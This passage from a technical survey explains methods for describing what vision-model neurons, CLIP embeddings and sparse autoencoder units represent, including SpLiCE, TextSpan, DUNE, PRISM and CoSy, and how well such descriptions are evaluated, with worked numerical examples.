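Dunlap and colleagues looked for where ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 fail by comparing the ImageNet photographs that both networks misclassified with those that both classified correctly. One of the two highest-scoring descriptions of the misclassified photographs was "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find photographs with people in them. ResNet-50 classified 67.2% of these correctly, compared with 70.0% of the others, and ResNet-101 classified 68.8% correctly, compared with 72.3%. This supports the description, but the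 differences are small.

### A sentence as a concept direction

CLIP maps sentences and images into the same space, so a sentence's vector can serve as a concept direction. If *t* is the vector for "a photo of something striped" and *z* is the vector for an image, *t · z* scores how striped the image is. Unlike a concept activation vector (CAV), a text vector can be computed without example images.

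Without examples, there is also no negative set, so the user can't tell which part of the sentence produced the score. One remedy is to subtract a more general vector. Dunlap and colleagues tried something similar as an alternative way to propose differences between two sets of images, subtracting one set's average image vector from the other's and having a language model put the result into words. With VisDiff's usual ranking step, the top description was right 68% of the time when one set mostly had a style or setting that the other lacked, such as cartoons compared with ordinary photographs. On the hard pairs, it was right only 12% of the time. Subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves "clipart", but "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning.

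CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation called the **modality gap**. Two unrelated photographs can have a higher cosine similarity than a photograph and its own caption. A phrase's similarity scores are therefore easier to interpret as a ranking of images than as absolute measures of how well the phrase fits each image.

### Writing an image vector as a list of words

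A single direction gives one score per image. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead rewrite the whole image vector as a weighted sum of word vectors. To reduce the modality gap, they first subtract the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from the words, then scale each result to length 1. SpLiCE then chooses the weights *w* that minimise:

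*‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), with every w ≥ 0*

The columns of *C* are the word vectors. The first term keeps their weighted sum close to the image vector *z*, while the second penalizes the total weight, so most weights become zero. Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because a negative amount of a word such as "tiger" doesn't describe anything.

Suppose there are only three words, their vectors are at right angles, and *λ* is 0.2. Each weight is then the image's projection onto the word minus 0.2, or zero if the result would be negative:

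| Word | Projection | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| grass | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| car | 0.10 | 0 |

Giving "car" a weight of 0.1 would reduce the squared error by 0.01 but add 0.04 to the penalty, so SpLiCE leaves it out. Real word vectors overlap, so SpLiCE has to calculate all the weights together, and a higher weight for one word, such as "zebra", can lower the weight for a related word, such as "stripes".

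SpLiCE's full vocabulary has 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in captions of web images. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that this dictionary is fixed, whereas related methods learn theirs. Every entry therefore has a name from the start, but SpLiCE can only describe images using entries on the list. Most images need between 5 and 20 entries. For the dog breed "curly-coated retriever", the main entries were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

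These lists leave out a lot. Bhalla and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. They argue that the missing part is mostly unrelated to meaning, since the rebuilt vectors still did well at classification. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 61.9% with CLIP's own vectors to 42.9% with SpLiCE's. The agreement between their predictions was only 51.3%. Part of the problem is that the vocabulary is limited to two words per entry, which excludes names such as "red-breasted merganser". Bhalla and colleagues got much better results on ImageNet when they added the class names.

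Peirone and colleagues propose a different method, GRACE, which learns to turn the similarities between an image and the words into weights. Training aims to preserve the similarities between images rather than reproduce each image vector exactly, so two photographs that were close together before should still be close afterwards. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy to 48.0% and agreement to 60.2%, so even the better list often leads to a different prediction. GRACE also rotates the word vectors to bring them closer to the images. This keeps the angles between the word vectors the same, but they no longer point in the directions CLIP's text encoder gave them.

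In an example with two similar videos, Peirone and colleagues set the weight of one word to zero. The measured similarity fell noticeably with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They consider GRACE's stability an advantage, because one wrong word affects the result less. But it also makes the list of words less useful for finding out which word mattered.

### Describing the parts of an embedding

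Words can also describe the parts of the model that produce the embedding. In the transformer version of CLIP, the image embedding is a sum of contributions from different layers, and each attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with their averages. Accuracy barely changed, so they concentrated on the heads in the last four layers.

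Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a large pool of sentences written by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence along whose direction the head's output varies most from image to image. It then removes that direction from the outputs and from the other sentences, and repeats the search. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1):

| Description | Text vector | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
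|---|---|---|---|
| A circle | (1, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| An oval | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| A triangle | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

TextSpan picks "a circle" and then "a triangle". "An oval" comes second in the first round, but it shares most of its variance with "a circle".

The top descriptions for one attention head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, which suggests that it specialises in shapes. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, letters, counting or locations. Someone still has to work out what each head's descriptions have in common. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT for this step, after people have labelled five heads as examples. The descriptions cover only what a head adds directly to the image vector, not how it affects later layers.

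### Training CLIP to have features with names

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) change CLIP's training so that individual entries of its vectors are easier to name. They set negative entries to zero and expand the vectors to 55,296 entries, fewer than 1% of which are active at a time. Images and texts use the same entries, so a user can name an entry by finding words that activate it.

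This is harder with an SAE trained on a finished model, because many of its units respond only to images or only to text. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined 5,000 SAE units from a model that answers questions about images. It classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as both.

The sparse version of CLIP reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary version trained for comparison, but was slightly better on average across six classification tests. It was worse at finding the right caption for an image (59.9% against 62.7%). Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it focuses on the main subject, while captions often mention several subjects.

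Interpretability was measured by how similar the images that activate the same entry are to one another. The average similarity was 0.549 for sparse CLIP, about 0.52 for two existing SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The gain is modest, and the measure doesn't show whether the names are right. Like built-in prototypes, the features explain only the newly trained model.

### Using text with models that never saw any

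An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, but a learned map can connect it to one. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, run the ImageNet training images through both the classifier and CLIP. They then choose a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that minimise the average of:

*‖Wf + b − z‖²*

Here *f* is the classifier's vector for an image and *z* is CLIP's. The dot product of a text vector *t* with the mapped image can be rearranged:

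*t · (Wf + b) = (Wᵀt) · f + t · b*

The last term is the same for every image, so *Wᵀt* is a concept direction in the classifier's own activation space. (Moayeri and colleagues use cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the mapped vector.) In a ResNet trained without labels or text, the classes that scored highest for "in a tree" often appeared in trees.

Moayeri and colleagues allow only linear maps because a more flexible map could change the meaning of the vectors. But even a linear map can use one feature to predict another. Suppose a classifier has a feature for zebras but none for stripes. If most striped things in the map's training images are zebras, the map will predict stripes from the zebra feature. Zebras will then score high for "stripes", and the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes stripes, even though a photograph of a striped shirt would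 score low.

The map can also lose information, because it is trained only to predict CLIP's vector. If the classifier relies on a faint camera artifact that CLIP's vector doesn't encode, no sentence will reveal it. The fit is also worse when the original space has fewer dimensions than the target space.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map but aims to translate only the features that matter for a particular decision. A language model and a vision-language model generate candidate descriptions from the image and the predicted class. This brings the text closer to what the classifier uses, but the candidates for an image labelled "zebra" will probably include "stripes" whether or not the classifier relies on stripes.

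### True of the images but unused by the model

A description can be true of a group of images without naming anything the model uses. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs meant to match ImageNet, but models trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of how the two sets differ was "photos taken from Instagram", which Dunlap and colleagues suggest may help explain the drop. However, VisDiff compared only the images, so it would give the same description for every classifier, including one unaffected by photographic style.

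SpLiCE has the same limitation when users apply it to a dataset. In CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues checked the class's 600 photographs by hand and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. This bias in the data is real, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on these photographs uses clothing to recognize women.

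Domino uses the classifier's predictions, but it groups the images in CLIP's space without using the classifier's activations. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used those activations instead, the slices were generally less accurate. The gap was much smaller when the classifier's errors came from a misleading correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a misleading feature also represents it.

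To find out whether the model uses the described property, the user has to change only that property and run the model again. For "people interacting with objects", the user could edit the people out of misclassified photographs. As a control, the user should separately edit out an equally large piece of background, because almost any change to a set of misclassified photographs will correct some predictions. If removing the people corrects 40 of 100 predictions and removing background corrects 10, the people contributed to the errors. If both correct 10, the cause may be something that often appears with people, such as a cluttered room.

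Changing an explanation's word weights is a weaker test because it changes the vector rebuilt from those weights, not the one CLIP normally uses. Bhalla and colleagues set SpLiCE's weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on celebrity portraits. Accuracy at recognizing glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%, so the two words do carry information about glasses.

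Gandelsman and colleagues removed heads from CLIP and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, in which the background can mislead a classifier about the kind of bird. Removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%. This shows that the heads influenced CLIP's predictions, which their descriptions alone could not show. But removing a head removes everything it contributes, so the result doesn't confirm each of its descriptions.

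## Handling neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron needs several descriptions, but most description methods produce only one. Suppose a neuron's 15 top-activating images show nine cat faces and six car fronts. "Cat faces" covers the larger group but omits the cars. "Animals and vehicles" covers all 15 images, but it also covers photographs of cows and bicycles that don't activate the neuron.

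A neuron's description can score well on tests even if the neuron also responds to unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) looks at a language-model neuron that an automated method had described as responding to "mathematical limits and infinity". The description scored 0.93 out of 1 at predicting which new passages would activate the neuron, but the neuron also responded to passages about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and the federal no-fly list.

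### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Two images can activate a neuron equally strongly for different reasons. Suppose a neuron in a vision model receives input from three units. Each unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight:

| Incoming unit | Weight | Activation, cat photo | Contribution | Activation, car photo | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
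| Headlights | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Shiny surface | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 5 for both photographs, but they come from different units. DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", uses this difference to split the neuron into subunits:

1. **Collect activations.** For DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each ImageNet training image and kept the 400,000 at which the neuron was most active, or about one in six.
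2. **Group them.** The method lists the contributions at each position, scales each list to length 1 and clusters the lists. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and leaves ambiguous cases out.
3. **Divide the weights.** If an incoming unit matters clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets its whole weight. If no group stands out, the subunits share the weight equally.
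4. **Add the subunits.** Their sum replaces the original neuron.

In the example, the cat subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the car subunit gets (0, 4, 0.5). The cat photo gives them activations of 4.5 and 0.5, and the car photo gives 0.5 and 4.5. Each pair still adds up to 5, so the model's output stays the same. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the original activations.

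Each group is in effect a prototype with a caption, so the user can check the caption against the images that most activate the group's subunit. PCX clusters the predictions for a class in a similar way, while DUNE clusters the activations of a single neuron. Bağcı and colleagues wrote their captions by hand, but a captioning method could generate them.

To test whether the subunits are easier to describe, they chose the single best concept for each subunit and used it to predict its activations on new images. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and real activations. SigLIP2 is a relative of CLIP, and ConvNeXtV2 is a convolutional network.

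| Vision model | Original neurons | DUNE | Best SAE tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DINOv2, large size | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

DUNE helped a lot with four of the models and hardly at all with ConvNeXtV2. Splitting the neurons of the smaller DINOv2 at random gave a correlation of only 0.13, so DUNE's gain on that model didn't come simply from having more units. DUNE was not consistently better than the best SAE, but it kept DINOv2's classification accuracy at 84.3%, compared with 81.3% for the SAE that reached a correlation of 0.33. Even at a correlation of 0.34, one concept per subunit leaves most of the variation unexplained.

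The subunits also made edits more precise. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove objects, such as a cake, from captions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. They asked the model whether the object was in the picture and switched off every subunit that had supported a "yes". This removed the object from 69% of the captions and kept 56% of the other objects mentioned. Switching off the original neurons gave a worse trade-off, with one setting removing the object from 55% of the captions and keeping only 41% of the other objects.

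DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. It also takes more than a day on one graphics processor for a single layer of DINOv2, although this only has to be done once.

### Clustering by meaning

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups inputs by meaning, regardless of which earlier units activated the neuron. Its experiments use four language models and no vision models, so they are only indirect evidence of how well this works for images.

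PRISM samples 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, which gives more variety than taking the 1,000 highest. A sentence encoder turns the excerpts into vectors, k-means sorts them into five groups, and a language model describes each group from its 20 most activating excerpts. For a vision model, an image encoder such as CLIP could replace the sentence encoder.

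Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test the descriptions, the researchers generated new text for each one and measured how often it activated the neuron more than ordinary text did. Chance level is 0.5. The best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, but the best of five descriptions borrowed at random from other neurons still scored 0.65, because the best of five is likely to score well by luck. Averaged over all five, a neuron's own descriptions scored 0.65 and borrowed ones scored 0.52. The descriptions are therefore informative, but many fit only loosely.

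### One broad concept or several

K-means returns five groups whether or not the neuron responds to five things. PRISM partly corrects for this by measuring how similar the five descriptions are. If they are nearly the same, the neuron probably responds to one concept.

HDBSCAN determines the number of groups automatically, but the result depends on the settings, so a statement such as "this neuron has eight meanings" partly reflects those settings. For the same layer of DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues got an average of 4.0 subunits per neuron when they collected 60,000 activations and 8.0 when they collected 400,000. Reducing the minimum group size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to 11.4.

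More consistent images within each group don't prove that a split is right either. If a neuron responds to all birds, dividing its images into songbirds, ducks and eagles will make each group look more uniform, even though "birds" was already a correct description. The split may still be informative if the network recognizes ducks by their bills and eagles by their wings, since DUNE would then be separating two ways the network recognizes birds.

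A harder case is the neuron that Mu and Andreas described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and interpreted as a detector of vertical rails. Clustering its images by object could produce three groups with accurate captions. The captions would have little in common, so PRISM's score would suggest several concepts, and the user might never notice the rails in all three groups.

The user can test this with images that fit the broad description but none of the groups, such as a penguin for the bird neuron or a garden fence for the rail neuron. If the neuron responds, the broad description is probably better; otherwise, the list of groups is safer. Someone has to think of the broad description first, which is easier when looking at all the groups side by side than when reading their captions one at a time.

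### What the neuron does at lower activations

A neuron's meaning can also change with the strength of its activation, so the top-activating images may show only one of its concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect these images account for. They switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the effect was distributed like this:

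| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

MILAN describes a neuron from its top 15 images. Each matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The total also includes many tiny changes, so the table doesn't show that any particular weak activation is important.

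Channel 136 in the network's last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs. Methods that looked only at the top images missed the dogs. The two concepts may be more related than they seem, since ImageNet has classes for huskies and dog sleds. Channel 140, by contrast, responded to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varied with the level.

One remedy is to describe each range of activations separately, as La Rosa and colleagues do with logical formulas. They use five ranges, and Oikarinen and Weng object that the resulting 15 concepts per neuron are hard to understand. They propose a single **weighted sum of concepts** instead:

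*activation ≈ w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …*

Each *P* is the probability that a concept is present in the image, and each *w* is a weight. The probabilities come from labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that can give several concepts a high probability in the same image. The method fits the weights to the neuron's full range of activations. It then builds a short list by adding one concept at a time, and stops at ten concepts or when another barely improves the prediction.

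Suppose the result for a neuron is 3 × snow + 1 × dog:

| Photograph | Probability of snow | Probability of dog | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Husky in the snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The weights show that dogs matter but that a dog alone won't put an image near the top. A logical formula such as "snow OR dog" would lose this difference, because Mu and Andreas first convert activations to "on" or "off". But a sum represents conditions poorly. If a neuron responds to grass only when animals are nearby, a sum of "grass" and "animal" will wrongly predict some activation for an empty lawn.

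On new images, the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of the ResNet-50's last block, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Some improvement was likely, since the other methods give only one description and are designed to explain only the highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 0 means no better than always using the channel's average and 1 is perfect, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best of the other methods scored 0.02. The weighted sums are clearly better, but they still miss most of what a channel does.

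### How much of the image a unit depends on

Even a unit with one consistent meaning can have an ambiguous label. A unit labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference a unit's **information scope** and measure it for SAE units trained on CLIP's patch vectors.

They take the five images that activate a unit most and make two crops of each, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. If the unit depends on local detail, its activation should stay on the same part of the picture. The **Contextual Dependency Score** measures how far the activation moves on average, as a fraction of the diagonal of the shared area.

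For a shared area of 13 by 13 patches, the diagonal is about 18.4 patches long. If all of a unit's activation jumps three patches across and four down, it moves a distance of 5, and the score is 5/18.4 = 0.27. For the smallest CLIP model they tested, Ro and colleagues count units above 0.14 as global and the rest as local. They chose a separate cut-off for each model from gaps in the distribution of scores:

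| CLIP model | Local units | Global units |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 |
| L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 |
| L/14, larger images | 22,323 | 10,445 |

The two groups also had different effects when Ro and colleagues removed them from the patch vectors. For B/16, removing the local units reduced the score for labelling every part of a scene from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global units barely changed it (26.0). This model has more than twice as many local units as global ones, which may explain some of the gap. The results for classifying whole images were less consistent. Removing the local units reduced B/16's accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%, but raised the accuracy of the model with larger images from 80.7% to 82.9%.

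The score measures whether the activation moves, which only indirectly indicates how much of the image the unit uses. A unit that responded evenly across the whole image would score close to zero and be classed as local.

Descriptions based on highlighted regions can be misleading for global units. In B/16, these units were most active at a few patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier work had found such patches mainly in plain backgrounds and linked them to information about the whole image. A highlight could therefore fall on empty sky, and a captioning model might write "sky" for a unit that reflects the whole scene. If the highlight jumps to a different part of the image when the user shifts the crop by one patch, the description shouldn't be based on that spot alone.

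## Testing whether a description fits the neuron

Suppose one method describes a neuron as "dog" and another as "animal". Both descriptions may fit all of its top-activating images, so to tell which is better, the user needs to know how well each predicts the neuron's activation on other images, including images that leave it inactive.

### One vector for the neuron, one for the concept

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all tests of whether a description fits a neuron follow the same pattern. One vector lists the neuron's activation on each probe image, another lists the probability that each image shows the described concept, and a formula turns the two vectors into a score. The tests differ mainly in the formula and in the source of the concept vector, which can be a labelled dataset, a group of raters, a model such as SigLIP, or an image generator.

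Their example uses six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active only for the first three, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" contains only ones. Three common formulas are:

*recall = images with both / images that activate the neuron*

*precision = images with both / images that show the concept*

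*IoU = images with both / images with either*

IoU is the score that Network Dissection uses, except that it counts whole images here instead of pixels.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every photograph that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of these three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other descriptions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. It is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

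These definitions treat the neuron's activation as the ground truth and the description as a prediction of it. Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, which swaps recall and precision. Readers therefore need to check which convention a paper follows before interpreting either score.

The test images should also be different from the ones used to produce the description, since a description may fit those by chance. For example, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a separate set of 50,000 ImageNet images for its tests.

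### Deleting half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 formulas to find out which ones users can rely on. Both checks start with the correct concept for a neuron. The **missing-labels check** randomly deletes half of the concept's positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The **extra-labels check** doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

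Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and the correct description fits exactly those 10:

| Formula | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because almost all of the images neither activate the neuron nor show the concept, and accuracy counts each of them as correct. AUC is the probability that an image that activates the neuron has a higher concept value than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. It changes when labels are missing but barely changes when there are extra ones. These weaknesses are much smaller for neurons that are active on more than a tenth of the images, but units in a sparse autoencoder are often active on far fewer.

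Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons from vision and language models as well as idealised ones. In the real checks, a formula passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons. Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off for the concept vector. They repeated the extra-labels check with real broader categories instead of random labels and got almost identical results.

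Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so they also compared the formulas on neurons with known concepts. They measured how well each formula scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81, but recall only 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, close to IoU, despite failing the missing-labels check, perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions were narrower versions of the right one. Most of the neurons tested were in final layers, and those in hidden layers may behave differently.

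Cosine similarity depends on the neuron's average activation, a weakness that neither check reveals. If the pets neuron's activations were 11 for pets and 10 for everything else, "animal" would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and "pet" only 0.74. Correlation subtracts the averages first, so it would still give "pet" a perfect score.

### What raters can't see in the top-activating images

Many studies show people a neuron's top-activating images and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the pets neuron. The survey that favoured Describe-and-Dissect worked this way. Studies use this method largely because it costs less. Recall requires ratings for only a few images, while the other formulas also depend on whether the concept appears in the rest.

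A common compromise is to take half of the test images from those that activate the neuron most and half at random. Correlation then fails the extra-labels check, although it passes when all the images are random. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of 50,000 images, and a description fits those 100 and 900 others. The description's precision is only 0.1. But the 900 extra images are just 1.8% of the total, so nearly two thirds of the time a random sample of 25 will contain none of them and the description will look perfect.

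Researchers can still show raters extra top-activating images if they correct for this afterwards by weighting each image according to how likely it was to be sampled. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a formula that passes both checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) has since addressed how to crowdsource ratings that cover more than the top images.

### Making pictures of the description

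No dataset is likely to have a label for a description such as "rusty hinge on a blue door". *CoSy* (Concept Synthesis) therefore gives the description to an image generator. It runs the generated pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

It uses two scores. One is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. This is also an AUC, but with the roles of neuron and concept reversed. The other is the **mean activation difference**, which subtracts the average activation on the control photographs from the average on the generated pictures and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations.

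Suppose two generated pictures have activations of 4 and 6, and four control photographs have 0, 1, 2 and 5. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The generated pictures average 5 and the controls average 2, with a standard deviation of 2.16 among the controls, so the mean activation difference is 3 / 2.16 = 1.39.

Kopf and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on output neurons, where the correct description is the name of the class. For a ResNet18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean activation difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random class names. Both scores can therefore separate correct descriptions from unrelated ones, which is much easier than separating them from almost correct ones.

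The generator can distort the result. If it can't draw the concept, a correct description will get a low score. It may also add things that the description doesn't mention. If the prompt is "kayaking", the picture will almost certainly include water, so unit 483, the scene classifier's neuron for water that isn't blue, could respond strongly even if kayaks have no effect on it. The wording of the prompt also affects the pictures. Kopf and colleagues tried five prompts with two generators and measured how closely the pictures resembled real photographs of the same 50 classes. The most detailed prompt generally did best and a badly worded one did worst. Asking for a close-up worked well for objects, and a plain "photo of" worked well for scenes.

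They also checked whether networks respond to the artificial look of generated pictures. In four networks, these pictures activated the output neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes. Neurons in hidden layers might be more sensitive to the artificial look, particularly those that detect fine textures.

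Both scores also favour descriptions that are too narrow, and a better generator would not solve this. If a neuron responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it more strongly than nearly every control photograph, so "black cat" will score about as well as "cat". The method treats every control photograph as a negative example, even though some of them show cats. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it needs scores that tolerate such missing labels, and these are the scores that fail the missing-labels check.

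They suggest measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with real ones, then combining the two as an F1 score. For the pets neuron, generated dogs would give "dog" a precision of 1, but the real top-activating images would include cats and lower its recall to 0.67. Its F1 score would be 0.8, compared with 1 for "pet". But researchers still use the original scores on their own. *LINE* (2026) applies them to a description method that also generates pictures, so a generator's mistakes could affect both the description and the test.

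### Letting a language model predict the activations

A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its activations. Chiaburu and colleagues use this idea to score descriptions of SAE units, adapting a test developed for language models. The captioning and explaining steps produce a description from the squares of top-activating images, as before. In the simulating step, a language model receives this description and the captions of ten new images, five top-activating and five random, each divided into a 4 by 4 grid of squares. It then predicts the unit's activation in all 160 squares.

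The **autointerpretability score** is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In a model that had processed bird photographs, one unit's description was a longer version of "green vegetation" that mentioned leaves and grass, and it scored 0.76.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with 16 people, who described two units and then predicted their activations as low, medium or high. One unit responded to branches and the other to water. Images that were easy for the language model also tended to be easy for people, and the correlation between their scores was 0.62. But this comes from only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87, so the real agreement could be weak or very strong. Both units also had unusually clear meanings, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can understand the many units with low scores, where a user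 would most want that evidence.

The language model predicted the activations better than the average participant did, scoring 0.66 versus 0.51 for branches and 0.88 versus 0.63 for water. Randomly shuffling the captions reduced the average score of one SAE from 0.35 to about −0.01, which confirms that the score depends on the captions' content.

Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. SAEs that keep only the largest weights did worst, averaging 0.16 or less. Their settings may be partly responsible, because they kept 20% of the 12,288 units (about 2,460) active for every patch, while the SAEs that did best kept at most 100 active.

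A low score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless. The captioner may have left out the relevant detail, or the language model may have misread the captions. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes. Most of the common words in the descriptions were also rather generic. Half of the test images are those that activate the unit most strongly, and this sampling can hide the fact that a high-scoring description is too broad. The study covers only the 200 units with the highest average activation in each SAE, so rarely active units are mostly missing.

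### Measures that disagree about the same units

Because these tests take a lot of computation, many papers rate SAEs with simpler measures, including how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations, how few units are active at a time, and how much its directions overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues compared six such measures with the autointerpretability score and found a strong correlation in only three of the pairs. Two of these correlations were the opposite of what they expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active units tended to contain at least one pair of nearly identical directions, although under the linear representation hypothesis an SAE should have both few active units and little overlap.

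Which units score better can depend on the measure. One of the six, the **monosemanticity score**, measures the similarity among the images that activate a unit. In the last layer of DINOv2, the original neurons had a higher monosemanticity score than the SAE units (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower autointerpretability score (0.28 against 0.35).

Part of the disagreement may come from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues multiply the similarity of each pair of images by the unit's activations on both, add up the results, and divide by the total number of pairs. A unit active on only 1% of the images can then score no more than about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. Dividing by the sum of the activation products instead would remove this penalty for rare concepts.

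### Checking units against human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from the concepts instead of the units. For each attribute that people have labelled in bird photographs, such as a striped belly, they look for the SAE units that match it best. They count a unit as active whenever its activation is above zero, and measure the match with the F1 score. Like Network Dissection, the method can only find concepts that somebody has labelled.

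An SAE may split one attribute between several units, so the method can combine up to three units. Suppose images 1 to 6 show a striped belly. One unit is active on images 1, 2 and 3, and has an F1 score of 0.67. Another is active on images 4, 5 and 7. If an image counts as a match when either unit is active, the pair correctly matches five of the six images and wrongly matches image 7, which raises the score to 0.83. Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a good match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

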